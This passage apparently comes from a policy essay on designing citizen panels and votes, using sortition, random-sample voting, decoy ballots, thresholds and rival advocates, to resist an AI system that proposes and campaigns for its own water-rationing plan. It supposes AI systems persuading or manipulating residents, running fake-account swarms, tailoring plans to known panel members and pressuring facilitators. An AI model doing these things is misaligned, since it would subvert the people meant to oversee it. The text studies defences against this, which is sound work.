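where *λ* is her stubbornness. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way towards full support. The first edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. If *λ* is 0.2, opinions eventually settle at about 0.64, nearly three times as large a shift. If *λ* is 0.5, they settle at about 0.545, which is slightly less than the shift from a single edit. A biased writing assistant is therefore most dangerous where people are open to persuasion, as assembly members are supposed to be.

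### Agents that deliberate for their users

Participants could catch many of these errors if they saw how the system had interpreted their views. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants their predicted rankings during a deliberation and letting them correct mistakes. This could help people who write in a dialect or a second language, whose preferences the models may predict less accurately.

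Experience with Habermolt suggests that few people will make corrections afterwards. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and then takes part in deliberations for her, which it can join without asking. In each one, the agent writes an opinion in her name, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The platform picks a winner with the Schulze method. The user can edit the notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and a weekly email points out the action most likely to misrepresent her.

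Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the similarity of the agents' opinions gives reason to doubt it. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written on their own began with the same phrase. Such opinions were generally more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. The comparison is rough because it includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and the people interviewed may have differed from other users.

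When a user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects only the agent's future contributions. She has to find and fix earlier ones herself. The platform also places each new statement in the middle of the existing agents' rankings until they review it, so a result can include votes on text that neither the agents nor their users have read.

Habermolt in effect gives users a veto over what their agents say, so what an agent says stands unless its user objects. The Japanese party Team Mirai requires approval instead. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the party's chatbot turns a citizen's account of a problem into a draft proposal, but the party receives the AI's summary only if she confirms that it matches her experience. Approval takes more of her time than a veto, and she can still approve a draft without reading it carefully. The chatbot also chooses the follow-up questions,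 so it can influence what she thinks to mention.

Statements that satisfy everyone may also be too vague to control an AI system. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement. AI judges rated Habermolt's method the best at representing the agents' views, but gave its statements only 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 2.9 to 3.9, but the judges disagreed about how well they represented the agents. If residents endorsed a statement as vague as "fair cuts", the operators would again decide what it meant.

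Some critics think a mediator should not aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together in their own way. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process is fair. For a vote on the graduated rule, a precise account of who objects and why would often be more useful than a statement everyone can accept.

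### Simulated participants and proof of personhood

An assembly's organisers know who its members are, but anyone can join an open online deliberation, including someone with thousands of AI-run accounts. A 2026 article in *Science* warned about malicious "AI swarms", groups of coordinated agents that pose as ordinary people. The agents could post different arguments in different styles, reply to one another and make it look as if there were a grassroots consensus.

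AI agents can influence a group without posing as a majority. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents with no role as mediators changed the conventions that human groups settled on. People and agents adapted to one another in small steps that each made sense at the time. An outsider might not be able to tell the resulting consensus from one that people had reached by themselves.

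Fake accounts can also change a count directly. If 900 residents support the graduated rule in an online poll and 1,100 oppose it, 201 fake supporters would reverse the result. Requiring support from groups with different opinions, as Anthropic did on Polis, would make this harder, but an attacker could disguise some of the accounts as members of the opposing group.

Proof of personhood is meant to show that each account belongs to a different real person, ideally without revealing who that person is. An organiser can check government documents, register people face to face or use biometric data. The World project, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises.

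Every method has drawbacks. Document checks exclude people without papers, in-person registration is hard for those who are ill or live far away, and people can't replace a stolen iris scan the way they can a password. In the imagined city, the easiest check would be a customer number, but tenants whose landlords pay the bill may not have one. Using customer numbers would also let the water system link residents' opinions to their accounts. An election office could instead issue each resident an anonymous code that the utility could not trace.

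Such codes do not show who wrote a message. A verified resident can let an AI agent speak for her, as Habermolt's users do, or rent her code to a campaign. If codes rented for $20 each, the 201 extra votes would cost $4,020. In a poll of 200,000 people with the same split, a campaign would need 20,001 codes, costing about $400,000, and would have to trust thousands of residents to keep quiet.

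## Rules that limit what a proposer can know, say and put to the vote

Besides hiding individual residents' opinions from the water system, the city could hide who will decide on the system's plan. If the city picks a panel of 100 before the system starts to write, the system can look up the members' meter readings and draft a formula that suits 51 of them. The city could prevent this by requiring the system to publish its final text before lots are drawn, so that it can tailor the formula only to the population as a whole.

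This order makes it harder to correct mistakes. If members notice that the plan lacks an exemption for home dialysis, they can't ask the system to add one without letting it rewrite the plan for a panel it now has information about. The city would have to draw a new panel for the corrected text or let the members make the correction themselves.

### Random-sample voting

A panel that meets for weeks can hardly stay secret, but people who vote from home can. Chaum (2022), in *Random-Sample Voting*, proposes that a small random sample of the electorate decide each question, with the voters' identities hidden until voting ends:

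1. The election authority shuffles the public list of voters and publishes the new order in encrypted form, so that it cannot change the order later.
2. On a date fixed in advance, data from a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls, determine which positions on the hidden list receive a ballot.
3. The selected voters receive paper ballots by post and vote online, using codes printed on them.
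4. After the vote, the authority decrypts the list, and anyone can check that the right people received ballots.

If a city samples 1,000 of its 100,000 voters to decide a question, a campaigner who doesn't know who was chosen must talk to 100 voters on average to reach one in the sample. Influencing the sample therefore takes about as much work as influencing the whole city. Sampling also demands less of the public's attention, since the city could hold 100 such votes and ask each voter to take part in about one.

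The water system might still identify some voters. A resident who suddenly asks its chat service detailed questions about the graduated rule has probably received a ballot, so the city would need to give voters somewhere else to ask their questions.

To discourage vote buying, Chaum lets anyone request a decoy ballot, which looks real but does not count. Suppose 9,000 decoys circulate alongside 1,000 real ballots. If a buyer pays $50 per ballot and all holders are equally willing to sell, she spends an average of $500 per real vote. Parkes, Tylkin and Xia (2017) conclude in *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* that decoys can significantly reduce a buyer's power, but they warn that machine learning can help buyers detect decoys and choose whom to approach. Decoys do not protect against persuasion, because a voter who has been persuaded will cast her real ballot that way.

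Chaum wants results so clear that an evenly divided electorate would produce them by luck about one time in a million. With 1,000 voters, this takes 576 votes in favour. A plan with 60% support would reach that number about 94% of the time, but one with 55% support would reach it about 5% of the time. The standard therefore works like a supermajority rule. Chaum suggests discarding results that are too close and holding the vote again with different settings. The city would have to set the conditions for a repeat vote beforehand, or the proposer could press for new votes until it won.

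Chaum says the technology, including decoys, has been used to run a binding election at the Council of Europe. That is evidence that the system can work in practice, but not that its voters resist a skilled persuader. They also vote without meeting, so they have less chance than assembly members to compare the messages they receive.

### False claims about personal traits

Organisers of assemblies set quotas so that the panel resembles the population, and usually rely on volunteers to describe themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much volunteers can gain by describing themselves falsely. In its example, a ten-seat panel on climate policy reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, because they make up 20% of the population. Only four of the 100 volunteers belong to this group.

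A volunteer who truthfully says she is more concerned is one of 96 people competing for eight seats, so her chance is about 8%. If she claims to be less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, so her chance is 40%. Organisers can't check an opinion, and she could easily guess that less concerned people rarely volunteer. In the imagined city, the water system could work out which groups had few volunteers and tell its supporters what to claim.

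Leximin, a widely used method for selecting panels, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Flanigan and colleagues prove that one person can sometimes raise her chance to 100% by lying. Suppose half the panel must be homeowners and half must be under 50. Nearly all the volunteers are older homeowners, a few are older tenants or younger homeowners, and none are younger tenants. The panel can meet both quotas only if it has as many younger tenants as older homeowners, so no older homeowner can serve. If one of them claims to be a younger tenant, the other older homeowners can serve, but only on panels that include her. Leximin therefore puts her on every panel to make their chances as high as possible.

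Data from eight real selections suggest that this is a practical problem. Leximin remained easy to exploit even when the researchers enlarged the pool of volunteers and let a person lie about only one trait. Methods that penalise high chances of selection became much harder to exploit as the pool grew, and just doubling the usual number of volunteers would help substantially. But in each of the eight cases, these methods gave at least one volunteer no chance of being selected.

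Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both extremes. Their method, Goldilocks, minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

If the average chance is 10%, a lottery with chances from 5% to 20% scores 2 + 2 = 4, while one that guarantees someone a seat scores at least 10 from the first term alone. On real data, Goldilocks came close to the best achievable results for both the highest and the lowest chance. Organisers can also publish an anonymised list of, for example, 1,000 possible panels and draw one in public. A volunteer who appears on 80 of them can then check that her chance is 8%.

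de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This makes the outcome as unpredictable as possible, which should hinder anyone who wants to bribe members before the draw. It also leaves the organisers no discretion beyond the quotas. The method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems, but volunteers' chances were less equal than under methods designed to equalise them. A variant can preserve chances that another method has set.

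None of these methods would help if the water system encouraged thousands of its supporters to volunteer, because quotas for age and region do not correct an imbalance in opinion.

### How many votes to require

An honest draw can also produce an unrepresentative panel by luck. If a share *p* of a large population supports a plan, the chance that at least *t* members of a random panel of 100 support it is the sum, for every *k* from *t* to 100, of

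C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 100. This assumes a simple random draw and members who vote as they would have done at home.

| Votes needed | 45% support | 55% support | 65% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 13% | 82% | over 99% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 18% | 87% |
| 67 | under 0.1% | 1% | 38% |

Suppose 45% of residents support the graduated rule and the system's campaign raises support to 55%. With a simple majority threshold, the chance of approval rises from 13% to 82%. With a two-thirds threshold, it rises only to about 1%, but that threshold also rejects a plan with 65% support more often than not.

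A high threshold protects the fallback whether it is good or bad. If residents want to repeal a formula that the operators like, a two-thirds rule helps the operators. A high threshold is also dangerous in an emergency. If the reservoir were nearly empty and the fallback were rotating shut-offs, a panel could reject a workable plan that 65% of residents support. The city could let a simple majority approve emergency measures for 30 days and require two thirds for anything longer. It would also have to limit renewals, or the system could keep a temporary rule in force for years.

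### Known panels, hidden panels and citywide votes

If the panel's membership is public, a proposer can approach the members one by one. On a panel of 100 with 45 supporters, the proposer needs only six more votes for a simple majority. If conversations with an AI model won over 48% of opponents, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, the plan would gain about 26 of the 55 opponents and reach 71 votes, enough even under the two-thirds rule. The effect could be much smaller if members also heard the other side, but the system could also spend far longer on each person than it did in the experiments.

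In a vote of all 100,000 residents with the same division of opinion, the system would need 5,001 converts and, at the same rate, more than 10,000 conversations with opponents. It could hold that many, but a campaign on that scale is hard to hide, and journalists and opponents would have time to answer it. The difference is bigger for bribery, because paying six people in secret is much easier than paying 5,001.

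When the panel is hidden, the proposer has to campaign across the whole city, and each member has more reason to study the question than she would in a citywide vote. But secrecy also makes the panel harder to hold to account, because residents could not find out whether a member worked for the bottling plant or was married to one of the operators.

Publishing panel members' names after the vote lets people check the draw, but it also lets a proposer reward or punish members later. A secret ballot limits this unless the vote is unanimous, which reveals how everyone voted. As a compromise, Chaum proposes that randomly chosen "verifiers" each learn one voter's identity, so that the public never sees the whole list.

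### Isolating the members

Courts protect some juries by sequestering them, which means keeping jurors away from outsiders and the news, often in a hotel. New York's former policy of sequestering juries in all criminal cases cost about $4 million a year. Isolation can also unnerve or anger jurors.

A judge who cannot afford to sequester a jury may keep the jurors anonymous. In 2013 a federal judge in Brooklyn refused to sequester the jury in a murder and racketeering trial because of budget cuts, according to *Impact of government budget cuts felt in Brooklyn Federal Court* (Miller, 2013). He accepted that the jury needed protection, since two of the defendants had a history of obstructing justice. ABA Journal's *US judge says he can't afford to sequester jurors in gang case* reports that he agreed to shield the jurors' identities instead.

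The city could sequester a panel for a three-day decision, but could hardly do so for one that takes several weekends. Members who go home can ask an AI assistant to explain the plan, and the company that built the water system may also have built the assistant. The city could provide a separate assistant and publish all its answers, so that each member could see what the others were told.

Isolating members also keeps useful criticism from them. If an outside hydrologist finds an error in the forecasts on the second day, sequestered members need a way to learn about it. Anyone could send evidence to a clerk, who would pass it to every member and publish it at the same time. In a heated dispute, the clerk might receive thousands of submissions, many of them written by AI, and would have to choose what the panel read first.

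### Public messages and rival advocates

Private messages help a proposer pass bad plans, so the city could require the system to publish everything it tells residents about a vote and to tell them all the same thing. This would stop the system from choosing which forecasts each resident sees, but it would also prevent it from telling a resident what she would have paid last summer under the new rule. A public calculator that let her enter her own meter readings could give her most of that information, if outside engineers had checked it and the operators could not see what she entered.

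Such a rule is easier to enforce against the utility than against its supporters. The city can bar the utility's billing chat service from discussing the vote, and it can inspect the service's logs. It has much less control over a supporter such as a bottling plant that runs its own chatbot. Limits on the length and speed of AI messages have the same weakness.

Rival advocates can answer a one-sided case, whoever makes it. Each side could question the other's witnesses in front of the panel, and the opponents could point out a forecast that the operators had left out. The opponents would need access to the reservoir data, time to study it and money for an engineer. If the city reimbursed opponents only when they won, groups without savings might never bring a challenge, but paying every opponent in advance would encourage frivolous ones. The city could pay for one team on each side, but then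 somebody would have to decide who spoke for the opposition, which could include people who want smaller cuts and people who want larger ones.

### Who writes and amends the question

Chaum proposes choosing the question by tournament instead of leaving it to the proposer. Anyone can submit a question, small random samples of voters choose between competing versions, and the winner goes to a larger vote. The order of the contests could decide the winner, as it could in the flying club, so the organisers should pair the entries by lot. An AI system could also submit thousands of versions of its own plan. Chaum suggests a small fee or a test that screens out bots, but a capable AI system might pass the test. A limit of one entry per verified person would work better.

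A drafting committee would be quicker than a tournament and could remove slanted wording. But if it could only edit the operators' text, the residents would still have to choose between the operators' plan and the fallback.

A right to amend limits what a proposer can gain from a take-it-or-leave-it vote. In the setter model, if the fallback is 60 and the median panel member's ideal is 100, the proposer can win approval for 140. If the panel can change the number before the final vote, the result is the median member's ideal of 100. This works only if the proposer cannot withdraw the plan after it is amended. Otherwise the proposer can threaten to withdraw it and leave the panel with 60 unless the panel restores the 140.

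Amendments also have risks. Members could promise every household more water than the pipes can deliver. If they can change cuts, prices and exemptions together, majority cycles may also return. Letting members amend only one number, such as the largest cut any household must accept, would avoid cycles but leave the proposer in control of the rest of the plan.

### Resubmission, repeat votes and trials

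A proposer that can resubmit a rejected plan to new panels is more likely to get it approved by chance. A plan with 45% support has a 13% chance of winning a simple majority on one randomly drawn panel of 100. If the system can submit it to five new panels in turn, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%. The city could require a year's wait after a rejection, but a panel of 100 also rejects a plan with 55% support about 18% of the time, and residents would then have to wait a year for something most of them wanted.

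Larger panels reduce both errors. With 1,000 members, a plan with 45% support wins less than once in 1,000 tries, and one with 55% support almost always wins. But 1,000 people can't discuss a plan together, and a larger panel gives no protection if the system's campaign produced the 55% support. Someone must also decide when a revised plan counts as new, since the system could change one figure by 1% and claim that the waiting period didn't apply.

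Persuasion fades, and repeat votes can take advantage of this. To protect minority rights from sudden swings in opinion, Chaum suggests changing them only after random samples have shown sustained support for the change. The city could apply this idea to water rules by requiring simple majorities from three different panels, several months apart.

| Support at the three votes | Chance that all three panels approve |
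|---|---|
| 55%, then 45%, then 45% | about 1.5% |
| 55% each time | about 55% |
| 65% each time | over 99% |

Requiring several votes blocks a temporary majority nearly as well as a single two-thirds vote does, and it rarely blocks a plan with lasting support of 65%. However, it takes most of a year and 300 members, and the AI system could campaign again before each vote.

A trial period lets the plan start sooner. The panel could approve the graduated rule for one summer, after which the rule would lapse unless a new panel renewed it. The trial protects residents only if the fallback after the rule lapses is safe. It also gives the proposer an early foothold. By Anesi and Yu's result, such a foothold cannot leave a special interest worse off when there is always a Condorcet winner.

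### Bagg's case for narrow questions

Most of these rules give more power to the people who organise the vote. The political scientist Samuel Bagg sees this as a reason to give citizens chosen by lot a narrower task. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), he argues that they are better at checking whether powerful interests have captured a decision than at making laws.

On this view, random selection closes three routes to influence. Interest groups cannot influence who is chosen, as they might with an appointment or an election. Members who serve briefly do not depend on future jobs in the industry they are judging. They also do not share the habits and blind spots of a political class. Companies could still bribe or threaten members, but the authorities can police this more easily than the prospect of a well-paid job after leaving office.

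Lawmaking would weaken these advantages because one law affects many others. Members would need years of training to judge these effects for themselves. During that time they could develop political careers or come to depend on the people who trained them. Shorter terms would make them more dependent on their advisers.

Bagg proposes "citizen oversight juries". Members would have to serve if selected, which reduces the bias from relying on volunteers. They would hear advocates for both sides over a few days or weeks, then apply a standard fixed in advance to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether officials approved a merger that harmed the public interest. An outside group could appeal for a jury, or the law could require one for every contract above a certain value. The jury could overturn the decision or refer it to judges or experts for review.

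Asking a panel whether the graduated rule is a good policy would fail Bagg's test. He thinks even approving or rejecting a finished law is too open-ended, because members must judge how it fits with everything else. A better question for an oversight jury would be whether the operators wrote the rule to favour the bottling plant. The city could define favouritism beforehand, for instance as giving the plant a cut less than half the size of the average household's. But a jury limited to such questions would have to accept a bad rule that favoured nobody. The city would need some other way to set the goals and limits that the jury enforced.

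Some supporters of sortition think this gives citizens too little power. The blog post *Bagg: Citizen oversight juries* (2022) calls the underlying ideas elitist and objects to citizens' strictly limited role. Bagg's own most serious worry is that another body with a veto could block reform and protect the existing order. In the water case, a large user that benefits from the equal cut could challenge every replacement before a jury.

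He also leaves out the danger of AI persuasion. A juror with no career to protect may still believe an AI adviser that gives her 40 claims in 15 minutes. Narrow questions help because rival advocates can check claims about one decision more easily than claims about a whole policy.

### When the organisers become the target

Bagg predicts that the facilitators of a legislature chosen by lot would become politically powerful and come under intense pressure from special interests. A citizen panel on water would create the same incentive to pressure facilitators, on a smaller scale. If a slanted briefing raised support among the members from 45% to 55%, the chance of approval would rise from 13% to 82% without anyone approaching a member. Keeping the members' names secret would not prevent this, because the proposer only needs to know who writes the briefing.

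A company can also target recruiters, moderators, drafting committees and software suppliers. They often work on one panel after another, so the company can offer them future contracts. Random selection removes this kind of influence over panel members. Bagg's main remedy is to let openly partisan advocates supply most of the information, so that nobody can present one side's case as neutral. The city could also assign moderators by lot from a qualified list, publish their contacts with the operators and bar them from working for the utility for several years afterwards. A strict ban would discourage some of the most experienced people from applying, especially in a small city where the utility is a major employer.

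Replacing the moderators with a shared AI system would remove the temptation of a future job, but one altered instruction could then affect every group in the city, not just the groups that one corrupt moderator leads. If the company that supplies the utility's AI also ran the moderator, the proposer would not need to corrupt an outsider. The city should at least buy the two systems from different companies and let outside auditors check the moderator's instructions before each panel meets.
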